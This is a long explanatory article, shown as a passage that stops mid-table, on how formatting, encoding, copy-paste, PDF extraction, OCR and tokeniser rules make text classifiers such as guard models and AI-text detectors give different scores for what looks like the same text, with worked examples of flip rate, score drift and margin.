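# Why the same text can get different classifier scores: formatting, encoding and copy-paste artefacts

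## What a text classifier reads and what it returns

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one or more classes, such as spam or wanted mail, safe or unsafe, invoice or complaint. Organisations use classifiers to filter email, moderate comments and route documents. An AI-text detector is a classifier that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and a guard model is one that checks whether a prompt or a model's reply breaks a safety policy. For each class, the classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the system acts when the score reaches a threshold that the operator has chosen. The score depends on the exact characters the classifier receives, including invisible ones. These characters vary with the channel, which is the route by which the text reaches the classifier, such as a web form, a file upload, an email import or a call to a programming interface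 (API).

A user of spaCy, an open-source library for language processing, posted an example titled *Text classification and whitespace* on the support forum of the annotation tool Prodigy. The user's classifier scored medical phrases for a class named FOLLOWUP. "Follow-up x-rays recommended" scored 0.601. Adding a full stop lowered the score to 0.501, and adding a line break after the full stop lowered it to 0.492. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the phrase with the full stop but not the one with the added line break, although a reader would find no difference between them.

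Someone replying in the thread attributed the change in score to the model's design. The model represents each token (roughly, each word or punctuation mark) as a list of numbers and computes the score from a weighted sum of these lists, so changing one token in a text of about seven can shift the result. The person was still surprised at how volatile the score was, and pointed to the amount of training data and whether it contained line breaks. The model is old, and one phrase scored by one model illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

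### From characters to a decision

A computer holds each character a reader sees as one or more code points, the numbers that the Unicode standard assigns to characters, and writes the code points as bytes to store or send them. Copying, exporting and scanning can each add artefacts, meaning differences in characters or layout that the author did not intend. When the text arrives, the operator's software turns the bytes back into code points and applies some text cleaning, meaning everything the operator does to the text before it reaches the tokeniser. The tokeniser splits the cleaned text into units from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each unit with a number. A single added character can change how the text is split.

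The model receives only these numbers. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, write the remaining steps as a chain of three functions:

p = N(E(P(x)))

Here x is the text. P converts it into the model's input, which consists of token numbers, token positions and any padding (filler tokens that let a computer process texts of different lengths together). E runs the trained model and returns one unbounded number per class, called a logit. N converts the logits into p, the list of scores, which are probabilities that add up to 1. The system then compares one score with the threshold or picks the class with the highest score.

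Kasa and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied only the technical conditions under which the model ran. When they repeated a run under identical conditions, they got the same logits down to the last bit on every configuration they tested. For classifiers of this kind, then, two different scores for what looks like one text indicate that either the running conditions or x differed. A channel artefact changes x before any of the three functions runs.

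### Code points and bytes

The usual notation for a code point is U+ followed by four to six hexadecimal digits. The letter e is U+0065, the ordinary space is U+0020 and the line feed is U+000A. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) specifies how UTF-8 turns these numbers into bytes. Code points up to U+007F, the ASCII set of unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation and simple spacing, take one byte each. Those up to U+07FF take two bytes, those up to U+FFFF take three, and the rest take four.

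Unicode can represent the letter é in two ways. The first is a single code point, U+00E9, which is 11101001 in binary. These eight digits don't fit in UTF-8's one-byte pattern, 0xxxxxxx, so they go into the two-byte pattern, 110xxxxx 10xxxxxx. Filling the free places from the right, with zeros in any left over, gives 11000011 10101001, or C3 A9 in hexadecimal. The second way uses two code points, the plain letter e (U+0065) followed by a combining acute accent (U+0301), which software draws on top of the letter before it. This version takes three bytes, 65 CC 81. Both versions appear as é on the screen, but a program that compares bytes or code points treats them as different strings.

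UTF-8 itself adds no further ambiguity, because each code point has exactly one valid byte sequence. The start of a file is partly an exception, because some software puts U+FEFF there as a signature called the byte order mark, and the same code point can also stand for an invisible space of zero width. Yergeau advises programs to ignore the mark where they can and to strip it only when necessary, since another process may rely on every character being present. If the mark is left in, the classifier receives one more character than the author typed.

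### Equivalent strings and the four normal forms

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) provides a remedy for double spellings. It defines two degrees of equivalence between character sequences. Canonically equivalent sequences, such as the two versions of é, represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is weaker, because the sequences represent the same abstract character or characters but may look or behave differently. The ligature ﬁ, one code point, is compatibility-equivalent to the letters f and i, the fraction ¼ to 1/4, and the no-break space to the ordinary space.

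Unicode defines four normalisation forms, each of which rewrites equivalent sequences as a single agreed sequence. The forms marked D split characters into their parts (decomposition), and those marked C split them and then recombine them (composition). An added K means that the splitting also follows compatibility equivalence. The table shows all four forms of the string Äﬃn, one of the Unicode Consortium's examples, typed with a single code point for Ä and a single code point for the ligature ﬃ.

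| Form | Rule | Result for Äﬃn | Code points |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFC | split canonically, then recombine | U+00C4 (Ä), U+FB03 (ﬃ), n | 3 |
| NFD | split canonically | A, U+0308 (two dots), U+FB03 (ﬃ), n | 4 |
| NFKC | split by compatibility, then recombine | U+00C4 (Ä), f, f, i, n | 5 |
| NFKD | split by compatibility | A, U+0308 (two dots), f, f, i, n | 6 |

In its *Normalization* FAQ, the Unicode Consortium asks programs always to treat canonically equivalent strings as equal. Without a normalisation step, a classifier may receive the two versions of é as different tokens. Applying the same form, NFC or NFD, to every text prevents this. NFKC and NFKD also replace ligatures and no-break spaces with their plain counterparts, but the Consortium warns that they "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text" because they erase distinctions that can carry meaning, for example by turning 2⁵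 into 25.

Joining two normalised strings does not always give a normalised string, so a system that normalises a title and a body separately may need to check the text where they join. All four normalisation forms also leave pure ASCII text unchanged. The full stop and the line break in the spaCy example are ASCII characters, so no Unicode normalisation would have brought the scores 0.501 and 0.492 together. Removing the line break would have, but according to the forum reply, line breaks are important context in some documents, and the library keeps them so that the model can learn from them.

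### Three kinds of classifier

Classifiers turn tokens into scores in different ways, so artefacts can affect their results in different ways. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of AI-text detectors, covers all three of the designs below.

Trained encoders are language models of moderate size, such as BERT, RoBERTa or DeBERTa, that developers train further on labelled examples of each class. According to *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2026), they perform exceptionally well when the texts they classify closely match the training texts. Text from a new channel may not match. Encoders also need little compute to run. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared them with larger safety judges on 563,216 question-answer pairs and proposes them as a first filter that passes harder cases on.

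Likelihood-based detectors need no labelled examples. They measure how much probability a reference language model assigns to the text. Binoculars, one of the detectors in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026), compares how predictable the text is under two models, while DetectGPT alters the text slightly and records how its probability changes. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) notes that the result depends on the reference model and on the text's length and structure.

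Operators can also use a language model as a classifier. Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, for example, writes out whether the content is safe or unsafe and, as *ExpGuard* (2026) describes, names the categories that unsafe content violates. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) uses three ways of reading such an answer: comparing the probabilities of the possible labels, restricting the first token to those labels, or letting the model write and then parsing the text. Parsing alone yields a label without a score, so an operator who relies on it sees a change only when the label changes.

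### Flip rate, score drift and margin

Let x and x′ be two versions of the same content, such as one typed and one pasted. The classifier gives x a score s(x), and the system flags x when s(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Four quantities describe the effect of changing from one version to the other.

The flip rate is the share of n texts whose decision D changes between the versions:

flip rate = (1/n) × (number of texts with D(x) ≠ D(x′))

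The flip rate doesn't depend on which decision was right. If 20 of 1,000 texts change from a wrong decision to a right one and another 20 change from right to wrong, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 4%.

Score drift is the size of the change in score, whether or not the decision changes. For a single score it is |s(x) − s(x′)|. For several classes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on in one version and q₁, q₂ and so on in the other, the usual measure is the total variation:

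TV = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

With two classes this reduces to the change in either probability.

The margin is how far a score would have to move to change the decision. For a score s(x) and a threshold t, it is |s(x) − t|. For a choice among classes, it is the gap between the two highest probabilities.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and scores can drift by 0.02. A text at 0.49 has a margin of 0.01, so an upward drift to 0.51 would get it flagged. A text at 0.95 has a margin of 0.45 and stays flagged whichever way it drifts. If the operator had set the threshold at 0.96 to avoid false alarms, the text at 0.95 would be the one whose decision could change. In the spaCy example, adding the full stop moved the score by 0.100 without changing the decision at 0.5, whereas the line break moved it by only 0.009 and changed the decision.

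Converting logits to probabilities makes scores near the middle of the scale more sensitive to small changes in the logits than scores near the ends. With two classes, a change in the gap between the logits that raises a score from 0.49 to 0.51 raises a score of 0.95 only to about 0.954.

For a choice among several classes, Kasa and colleagues prove that the decision can change only if the margin is at most twice the total variation. The factor is two because the leading class can lose what the runner-up gains. Suppose a document router scores a document 0.48 for invoice, 0.44 for complaint and 0.08 for other, and an artefact changes these scores to 0.45, 0.47 and 0.08. The original margin was 0.04, which is less than twice the total variation of 0.03, and the document now goes to the complaints desk. Meeting the condition does not guarantee a change. In tests that varied how many texts were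 processed together in a low-precision number format, all 375 label changes met the condition, but only 56.5% of the predictions that met it changed.

In the same tests, labels changed in 30.6% of cases with a margin below 0.01 but in only 0.18% of cases with a margin of 0.25 or more. These changes came from rounding differences on an unchanged input. When a change in padding altered the input itself, labels also flipped at wider margins. Formatting artefacts alter the input too, so a wide margin protects against them less than these percentages suggest.

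How many flips a given drift produces depends on where the scores lie. If scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an artefact raised each by 0.02, the 2% of texts between 0.48 and 0.50 would cross a threshold of 0.5, so the flip rate would equal the drift. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studied how far developers can compress a decision model before its decisions change, found a similar relation. For compression by rounding the model's weights, the median ratio of flip rate to mean total variation was 0.92. Across all forms of compression the relation was looser, with the ratio between 0.5 and 2 in 57% to 79% of configurations, depending on the group of test items. Because the study tested compression rather than formatting, the relation is a reasonable first guess for channel artefacts, but an operator would have to check it.

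The flip rate can badly understate how far scores move when they start far from the threshold. *Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026) measured how personal attributes shift language models' choices between two people in medical allocation. Information about caregiving produced the study's largest shift in probabilities, in DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the flip rate was only 0.19 because some of those probabilities started well below 0.5 and stayed below it. Tracking both drift and flips would show an operator how far the scores moved and how many decisions changed.

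Neither quantity reveals whether the decisions are correct. For that an operator needs labelled texts and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of texts that should not be flagged but are:

FPR = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts

The false positive rate (FPR) can rise by a large proportion even when the flip rate is small. Suppose a classifier flags 10 of 1,000 harmless texts, an FPR of 1%, and exporting the texts to PDF raises every score by 0.02. If five more harmless texts had scores less than 0.02 below the threshold, they are now flagged too. The flip rate is only 0.5%, but the FPR has risen by half, to 1.5%.

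## How copying, exporting and scanning change a text

A PDF export can raise a score, as in the last example, only because it changes some of the characters. These changes are fairly predictable if you know how each channel stores and transmits text. For example, someone who types "The café's first refund wasn't paid." into a plain web form, with é as one code point and straight apostrophes (U+0027), sends 36 code points, including the spaces and the full stop.

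The table shows how the same sentence typically looks after being copied, exported or scanned in other ways. The symbol ⏎ marks a line feed (U+000A). The rows are illustrations, not measurements, and a real export may show only some of the changes in its row.

| Channel | What arrives | Difference from the typed version | Code points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form, typed | `The café's first refund wasn't paid.` | none | 36 |
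| Word processor | `The café’s first refund wasn’t paid.` | U+2019 for U+0027, twice | 36 |
| Copy from a PDF | `The café’s ﬁrst re-⏎fund wasn’t paid.` | U+2019 twice; U+FB01 for f and i; added U+002D and U+000A | 37 |
| Web page, HTML source | `<p>The caf&eacute;'s first refund wasn't paid.</p>` | two tags; eight ASCII characters for é | 50 |
| Chat window, Markdown source | `The café's **first** refund wasn't paid.` | four asterisks (U+002A) for bold type | 40 |
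| Chat model's reply with an unusual space | `The café's first refund wasn't paid.` | U+202F for U+0020 after "first" | 36 |
| Quoted email | `> The café's first refund⏎> wasn't paid.` | U+003E and a space before each line; U+000A for one space | 40 |
| File read in the wrong encoding | `The cafÃ©'s first refund wasn't paid.` | U+00C3 U+00A9 for U+00E9 | 37 |
| Scan | `The cafe's flrst refundwasn't paid.` | e for é; l for i; one space missing | 35 |

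Three of the versions have 36 code points, so a check on length alone would miss both the curly apostrophes and the unusual space.

### PDF files

A PDF file records which glyphs (letter shapes) to draw and where to draw them on the page. It doesn't have to contain words, lines or paragraphs, so a program that extracts the text has to infer them. The program turns a wide gap between two glyphs into a space and a move down the page into a new line. As a result, a paragraph typed as one line comes out with a line break at the end of every printed line, and a word hyphenated across two lines stays split, as in "re-" and "fund".

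Typesetting software often draws f and i as one shape, called a ligature. The copied text contains either two letters or the single code point U+FB01, depending on how the file maps its shapes to characters. *Lightweight and Production-Ready PDF Visual Element Parsing* (2026) describes an extraction pipeline with a separate step that replaces ligatures with plain letters, replaces non-breaking or invisible spaces with ordinary ones, and rejoins words that a line break has split.

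Page layout can also put words in the wrong order. If the sample sentence runs over a page break, the running header can land in the middle of it, and the classifier receives "The café's first refund 14 Annual Report wasn't paid." On a two-column page, a program that reads straight across will mix the lines of both columns. *A Comparative Study of PDF Parsing Tools Across Diverse Document Categories* (2024), which tested ten open-source parsers on six categories of document, lists word order in multi-column layouts, wrongly split words, hyphenation and letters with diacritics as difficulties.

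*AdaParse* (2025), which chooses a parser for each document, also reports scrambled characters, substituted words and corrupted references. The most severe failure it reports is the loss of an entire page, which happened with the parser that was otherwise the most accurate. An operator who picks a parser by its average accuracy can therefore still get some very incomplete texts. Changing the parser can also change a file's score when the file itself has not changed.

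Extraction also removes formatting. *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads* (2026) checked 126 pieces of formatting, such as bold type, highlighting and strikethrough, in PDFs created by software rather than scanned. Plain text extraction located the passage in 107 cases and recovered the formatting in none. The study found the same pattern in Word files. In a PDF, a strikethrough is only a thin line across the letters, and a highlight is a coloured rectangle behind them. If an editor had struck out the sample sentence, the classifier would receive it as ordinary text. Methods that compare the positions of such lines and the letters did better, but even the two best recovered only 65 of the 126.

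In 18 of the cases, the text was missing from the file's text layer. One extraction tool found four of these passages by switching to image recognition without notifying the user. A single tool's output can therefore combine characters stored in the file with characters inferred from an image.

### Word processors, web pages and chat windows

Word processors change characters while the author types. Autocorrect turns straight quotation marks into curly ones and, in many programs, two hyphens into a dash. Under French settings it also adds a no-break space (U+00A0) before certain punctuation marks. The author sees these changes and usually wants them, but a colleague who types the same words into a web form produces a different string.

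A text can contain many kinds of space. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a pipeline for cleaning the text of digitised books. The pipeline converts 15 code points to the ordinary space, including the no-break space, the narrow no-break space (U+202F) and the wide space used in East Asian typesetting (U+3000). It also removes two zero-width characters, U+200B and U+FEFF.

The HTML source of a web page contains the words together with tags that mark paragraphs, headings and links, and the browser turns this source into the text on the screen. Someone who copies text from the browser gets the on-screen version, while a program that fetches the page gets the source. If the program converts the source badly, it may pass on tags, menu items or codes such as `&eacute;` in place of é.

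Language models commonly write in Markdown, which uses plain characters to mark layout, such as asterisks for bold type and a number sign for a heading. Chat windows render these characters as formatting. Depending on the program, a copy button may copy the source with its asterisks, while selecting the text with a mouse copies the rendered version without them. A reply sent directly to another program through an API usually keeps its Markdown characters.

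Some characters that look as if a program added them come from the writer, whether a person or a language model. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) counted em dashes in about 240,000 words of prose by twelve chat models from five providers. Meta's Llama models produced none, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic produced many. The study attributes the dashes to Markdown in the training data, with the effect strengthened by later training, but this explanation is harder to test than the counts. Word processors also insert em dashes, so an em dash in pasted text doesn't show which program or writer put it there.

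APIs can also add characters to a text. In *Streamed web_search citations leaking citation markers into text output* (2026), a developer reported that answers from OpenAI's gpt-5.5 arrived with the invisible code points U+E200, U+E201 and U+E202 around web citations. Software that removes these characters leaves a string of meaningless letters and digits in the middle of a sentence. A classifier that checks the model's replies would therefore receive different text before and after the removal.

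### Email and wrong encodings

Many mail programs wrap plain-text messages at a little under 80 characters per line. When someone replies, the program puts a > before each quoted line, and each further reply adds another. A long exchange may consist largely of these symbols, short lines and repeated signatures. A classifier can learn to use such line wrapping as a cue during training.

Email is also often sent in an encoding that writes é as the six characters =C3=A9, so that older systems can pass it on. The receiving program normally converts them back, but an import that reads the raw message without converting them produces "caf=C3=A9's" instead of "café's".

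The more familiar encoding error occurs when a program reads text using a different encoding from the one it was written in. In UTF-8, é consists of the bytes C3 and A9. Windows-1252, an encoding common in older Western European software, uses one byte per character, with C3 for Ã and A9 for ©. A program that expects Windows-1252 therefore shows "cafÃ©". The curly apostrophe has three bytes in UTF-8, E2 80 99, which become the three characters â€™. The version from the word processor would arrive as "The cafÃ©â€™s first refund wasnâ€™t paid.", with 41 code points. If a program saves the damaged text as UTF-8 and the next one also reads it as Windows-1252, the original é becomes four characters, ÃƒÂ©.

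Unicode normalisation does not repair this damage, because every character in the result is valid. NFC leaves the string unchanged, and NFKC makes it slightly worse by rewriting ™ as the letters TM. The text can still be repaired, because the original bytes can be worked out from the wrong characters.

The opposite mistake, reading Windows-1252 text as UTF-8, is harder to undo. Windows-1252 stores é as the single byte E9, which in UTF-8 can only start a three-byte sequence. If an apostrophe follows, the sequence is invalid, and a UTF-8 decoder usually replaces the E9 with the replacement character � (U+FFFD). The same happens to è and ê, so the new text doesn't show which letter was there.

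Errors of this kind still occur in current systems. Programs often exchange text in JSON, a data format in which `\u00e9` can stand for é. A developer reported in *GPT-4o returning malformed Unicode like \u0000e6 instead of æ* that the model's replies sometimes contained two extra zeros in such a sequence, even with identical prompts. Software that reads the sequence correctly then produces a null character (U+0000) followed by two ordinary characters, so the sample sentence would contain "caf", a null character and "e9's". Another developer reported in *Incorrect HTML decoding for Non-Latin Language Output for the Response API* that one OpenAI API returned sound HTML in Japanese, Korean and Hindi, but a second returned garbled text for the same task. These single users' accounts can't show how often such errors happen, but they do show that the choice of API can matter as much as the choice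 of file format.

### Scanning and character recognition

A scan is a picture, and optical character recognition (OCR) turns the picture into code points. The usual measure of its errors is the character error rate, which compares the output with a correct transcription:

CER = (S + D + I) / N

S, D and I are the numbers of characters substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of characters in the correct text. In the scanned sample, OCR replaced é with e and i with l and dropped one space, so S = 2, D = 1, I = 0 and the CER is 3/36, or 8.3%. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to words, so a few wrong characters can make most of the words in a short text count as errors. In the sample, two of the six words are misspelled and two have merged into one, which counts as a substitution and a deletion, so the WER is 4/6, or 67%.

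*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates on historical newspapers, books and manuscripts. The mean CER was 5.2% for French, 9.9% for English and 28.2% for German, and the mean WER was 19%, 26% and 87%. Its German example contains typical errors: a capital T read as L, a final r read as t, and missing spaces between words. Old German printing also used a long form of s that software tends to misread as f or l. The German figures need some caution because native speakers rated the German part of the dataset poorly. Piryani and colleagues attribute this to errors that remained in the supposedly correct text.

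When a page mixes alphabets, OCR can choose the wrong one and produce errors that readers cannot see. The Latin letters e and p (U+0065 and U+0070) look the same as the Cyrillic letters е and р (U+0435 and U+0440). Such lookalike characters are called homoglyphs (*Data interference*, 2025). In *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text*, Ochilov, Narzullayev and Zaripov (2026) classified 359 cases of OCR choosing the wrong alphabet in official and technical documents from Uzbekistan, where both alphabets are in use and often appear in the same sentence. Just over half of the errors affected a single character, and 32 changed a whole word to the other alphabet.

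These errors were almost five times as dense on mixed pages as on pages with one alphabet. Yet one group of mixed pages had the lowest CER of all, 3.5% against 5.8% for the whole test set. Ochilov and colleagues explain that the mixed pages came mostly from modern reports with good print quality, so most other errors were rare. They advise caution about the exact ranking because the group had only 387 lines. A low overall CER can still hide frequent errors of one type, and these matter for a classifier because it processes a word in the wrong alphabet as a different word.

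Newer OCR systems based on vision-language models, which are language models that also process images, can replace words with others of related meaning or add passages that are not on the page. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) describes both kinds of error in tests on historical documents from Uruguay. An older program might turn "refund" into "refnnd", which a spelling check would catch. A newer one might write "payment", which nobody would notice without looking at the scan. The study did not measure how such errors affect later tasks.

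A lower character error rate (CER) doesn't guarantee better results when a language model uses the extracted text. In *Beyond OCR Accuracy*, Vatsi, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2026) compared two pipelines that read text in blurred images and used the same language model to answer questions about it. The benchmark had 4,013 images and 7,000 questions. The pipeline with a CER of 0.42 answered 42.83% of the questions exactly right, and the one with a CER of 0.46 answered 57.50%. Vatsi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of error, since a missing product name or number hurts an answer more than small errors elsewhere.

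That explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two pipelines under heavy blur, and the task was question answering, not classification. The result also depends on the measure, because the pipeline with the lower CER did better on string similarity, which gives credit for partly correct answers (0.59 against 0.54). The finding is best taken as a reason not to rank OCR engines by CER when the difference is small.

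Over a wider range of error rates, *Syllable- and Word-Level Evaluation of Tibetan OCR* (2026) found that results on all three of its tasks (part-of-speech tagging, name recognition and translation) declined as error rates rose, with name recognition declining most. This agrees with an earlier result that Piryani and colleagues cite, in which the F1 score for name recognition (a combined measure of precision and completeness) fell from 90% to 50% as the character error rate rose from 2% to 30%.

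Classifying a whole document seems to be more tolerant of errors. It can draw on many words, so losing one matters less, and studies from before large language models found that OCR errors did little harm to text categorisation with simple word-counting methods. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) compared handwriting recognition output for Greek papyri with artificial versions that had the same number of errors, each placed on its own. The real output reduced accuracy less than the artificial versions did, on tasks that included identifying the type of document. Three quarters of the errors in the real output touched another error, which left longer stretches of text intact. Of the four-letter sequences in the correct edition, 60% survived in the real output and 37% in the artificial versions. The paper's explanation is that this clustering protects accuracy, although its attempt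 to imitate the clusters did not fully reproduce the effect.

How much errors cluster depends on the engine. In the Tibetan study, one engine made 49.8% of its character errors in the worst tenth of the lines and left 28.2% of the lines without errors. Another spread its errors almost evenly and left only 0.1% of the lines without errors. If each line were a separate message, the first engine would leave many texts unchanged and badly damage a few, while the second would change nearly every text a little. Two such engines could therefore produce different score drift and flip rates even at the same character error rate.

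### Unusual spaces from chat models

In 2025 users began to report that some chat models wrote the narrow no-break space, U+202F, in place of an ordinary space. *Unseen Marks*, a note from the analyst firm Aragon Research, reports the company Rumi Technologies' finding that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini inserted the character, particularly in longer outputs such as essays, but GPT-4o did not. In *GPT-5 (non-reasoning) outputs U+202F (narrow no-break space) instead of normal spaces*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user Patrik described the same substitution in table headers, headings and sometimes running prose, and said it had also started to appear in old conversations that had never contained it. A second user confirmed the problem.

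Some versions of these models produced the character. This is reasonably well established, because separate users reported it in several models. It is unclear how often it happened, since none of the reports gives a rate. The cause is disputed. According to Aragon Research, OpenAI told Rumi that the characters were "a quirk of large-scale reinforcement learning" (a stage of training that rewards preferred outputs) and not a watermark (a hidden sign that identifies the text as a model's). Aragon Research remained sceptical because the placement looked systematic. Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, also regards quiet use of Unicode characters by OpenAI and Anthropic as a partial form of watermarking.

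The watermarks that the two companies have since announced act on word choice instead. Anthropic says its method leaves a statistical pattern in Claude's choice between equally suitable words. OpenAI's method, textGrain, adds no hidden characters or invisible spaces, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT začne v EU tajně značit své texty. Pouhým okem to nepoznáte*. This fits OpenAI's denial but doesn't prove it, because a company could have tried one method in 2025 and adopted another in 2026.

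The character would be weak evidence of machine authorship anyway, because French typography uses it before some punctuation marks and any program that handles the text may replace it with an ordinary space.

### Company records and the 2018 study

Companies had these problems well before chat models. *Training and Prediction Data Discrepancies* (Apostolova and Kreek, 2018) lists several ways that firms' training data for document classifiers gets damaged. Staff may shorten or delete texts under a storage policy, and faulty conversions between encodings are common. If a firm has lost the original image of a scan, it has only the output of OCR engines, which vary in quality and may have been replaced over the years. Apostolova and Kreek also asked specialists to explain oddities in historical industry datasets. Some documents had lost part of their text during an export, and others contained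 a lot of text unrelated to the label. A classifier trained on such an archive is then used on current documents, which are presumably cleaner, so its test results on the archive are a poor guide to its accuracy in use.

To measure the gap, Apostolova and Kreek took about 19,000 forum messages, a million Yelp reviews, and 115,000 documents of five easily distinguished types. They kept 30% of each collection clean for testing and damaged the rest by increasing amounts. At the 50% level, for example, they cut half of the documents to half their length, mixed unrelated text into half, and gave some the wrong labels. They then trained three kinds of classifier, all older than today's trained encoders, on the damaged texts.

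Accuracy on the clean test set was on average 25% higher than accuracy measured within the damaged data at the 50% level, and 11% higher at the 25% level. Apostolova and Kreek conclude that tests on noisy archives make a classifier look worse than it is. This holds for their set-up, but wrong labels must account for part of the gap, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the label is false. They added all types of damage at once, so the effect of the text changes alone is unknown. The classifiers' tolerance also varied. One neural network lost little accuracy on the five document types up to the 50% level, but its accuracy fell steeply on the forum messages.

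The experiment also left out two of the causes that Apostolova and Kreek had listed, encoding errors and changes of OCR engine. It tested only classifiers trained on damaged texts and used on clean live ones. It did not test the reverse, which happens when an operator trains a classifier on typed text and later starts accepting scans or PDFs.

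## How tokenisers turn small character changes into a different input

An artefact can change a score only if it changes the tokeniser's output. Some tokenisers replace a line break with an ordinary space, so a wrapped paragraph and an unwrapped one produce the same token numbers. Others turn the line break into a token, so the two versions give the model different inputs.

Most tokenisers work in four stages. A normaliser rewrites or removes certain characters, and a pre-tokeniser cuts the text into roughly word-sized pieces. A subword model then divides these pieces into units from the vocabulary, and the last stage adds special tokens, such as markers for the start and end of the text.

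*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of 14 widely used tokenisers, three of which represent the main families. mBERT, the multilingual version of Google's BERT, uses WordPiece. XGLM, a multilingual language model from Meta, uses the Unigram method through the SentencePiece library. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, uses byte-level byte-pair encoding (BPE), and the encoder RoBERTa adopted GPT-2's splitting rules.

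### The built-in normaliser

The normaliser is part of the tokeniser's settings, so it runs even if the operator does no other text cleaning. XGLM's normaliser applies NFKC, the form that also replaces ligatures and no-break spaces. The tokenisers of Qwen-3 and Aya apply NFC, and TokenMonster applies NFD. The other ten apply none of the four forms, so their vocabularies can contain a separate token for each version of é.

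Some normalisers also change letters. The uncased version of BERT lowercases the text and strips accents, so "Café", "café" and "cafe" all give the same tokens. Losing an accent in a scan therefore doesn't change the model's input, but "résumé" and "resume" also become the same word. The mBERT version among the 14 keeps capital letters.

Unicode's normalisation forms don't merge all alternative spellings of a word. Brahma, Karthika and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages*, studied 17 Indian languages in which writers can spell the same nasal sound in two ways. The Hindi word for "inside", for example, can contain a full letter n (अन्दर) or a dot above the line (अंदर), and a tokeniser may represent the two spellings with different tokens. A rule that rewrites the dot as the matching consonant changed 4.36% of the 312,500 words in a test set.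 BPE tokenisers with 128,000 entries used 1.664 tokens per word when trained on the rewritten text, compared with 1.717 when trained on the original. That saving is small, but if a classifier's operator applies the same rule to incoming text, the classifier also receives one version of the word instead of two.

### The pre-tokeniser

BERT's pre-tokeniser cuts text at whitespace and punctuation. GPT-2's cuts at whitespace and wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet, but keeps each of seven English endings ('s, 't, 're, 've, 'm, 'll and 'd) whole. GPT-2 therefore splits "Google's" into Google and 's, while mBERT and XGLM split it into Google, an apostrophe and s. This exception covers only the straight apostrophe. If a word processor inserts a curly one, GPT-2 also separates the apostrophe from the s.

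GPT-4's pre-tokeniser cuts a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 and 45. If a spreadsheet exports the same number as 12,345, the groups are 12 and 345.

Altıntaş and colleagues distinguish four treatments of whitespace:

- Collapsed: the tokeniser turns tabs, line breaks and runs of spaces into one space. mBERT and XGLM do this.
- Learned: the pre-tokeniser keeps each run of whitespace as one piece, and the subword model divides it into tokens learned from training data. Eight of the 14 do this, including the tokenisers of Llama-3.2 and GPT-4o.
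- Manual: the tokeniser also keeps the runs, but its developers defined the whitespace tokens of various lengths by hand. Phi-3 and Gemma-2 use this treatment.
- Individual: each whitespace character becomes its own token, as in GPT-2, so text with a lot of indentation becomes very long.

The remaining tokeniser, ByT5, works on single bytes and needs no whitespace rule.

Only collapsing removes line-wrapping artefacts, and it also removes layout that carries meaning, such as the indentation in program code.

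### The subword model

WordPiece splits a word by taking the longest vocabulary entry that matches its start, then repeating this on what remains. It marks each piece after the first with ##. If it reaches a point where no entry matches, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token, the same one used for every other unknown word. Unigram gives every vocabulary entry a probability and picks the most probable split.

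BPE starts from single characters or bytes and joins neighbouring units in a fixed order, learned by counting frequent pairs in a training corpus. It doesn't look for the longest match. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2. "Thing" becomes T and hing (tokens 51 and 722), although the vocabulary also contains Th (817) and ing (278). Lower-case "the" is token 1169, "than" is 14813 and "thanks" is 27547. The numbers don't encode spelling, so the model has to learn from its training data that "than" and "thanks" share four letters.

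A common word usually has its own token, and one wrong letter can split it into several rarer tokens. GPT-2, mBERT and Llama-3.2 represent "doctor" as one token. Altıntaş and colleagues show that the typing error "doctro" becomes doct and ro in GPT-2, doc and ##tro in mBERT, and do, ct and ro in Llama-3.2. ByT5 produces six tokens for either spelling, with only the last two swapped. A misplaced space can have a similar effect. In mBERT the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count) is two tokens, but "güns ayısı" is four.

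Byte-level BPE can encode any character because it can fall back on the character's UTF-8 bytes. A curly apostrophe can take up to three tokens, one per byte. WordPiece has no such fallback. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced "Japan" with its flag emoji, GPT-2 produced two tokens, while mBERT and XGLM produced the unknown token. But their overview table lists XGLM as having a byte fallback, so operators using XGLM should check how it treats unusual characters.

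### Special tokens

BERT's tokeniser puts one marker at the start of the text and another at the end. Classifiers built on BERT usually compute their scores from the model's output at the start marker. If the input has two parts, such as a title and a body, the tokeniser puts a separator between them. Guard models built from chat models often place the text inside a longer template with role markers and the safety policy. Any padding tokens are also added at this stage. Artefacts don't change these markers, but the markers count towards the model's length limit.

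### The sample sentence in three tokenisers

The table applies the rules above to "The café's first refund wasn't paid." The entries describe what the normaliser and pre-tokeniser do, and the subword model may then split the pieces further. "No change" means the model receives the same tokens as for the typed sentence.

| Change to the sentence | mBERT (WordPiece) | XGLM (SentencePiece) | GPT-2 (byte-level BPE) |
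|---|---|---|---|
| All in capitals | different tokens | different tokens | different tokens |
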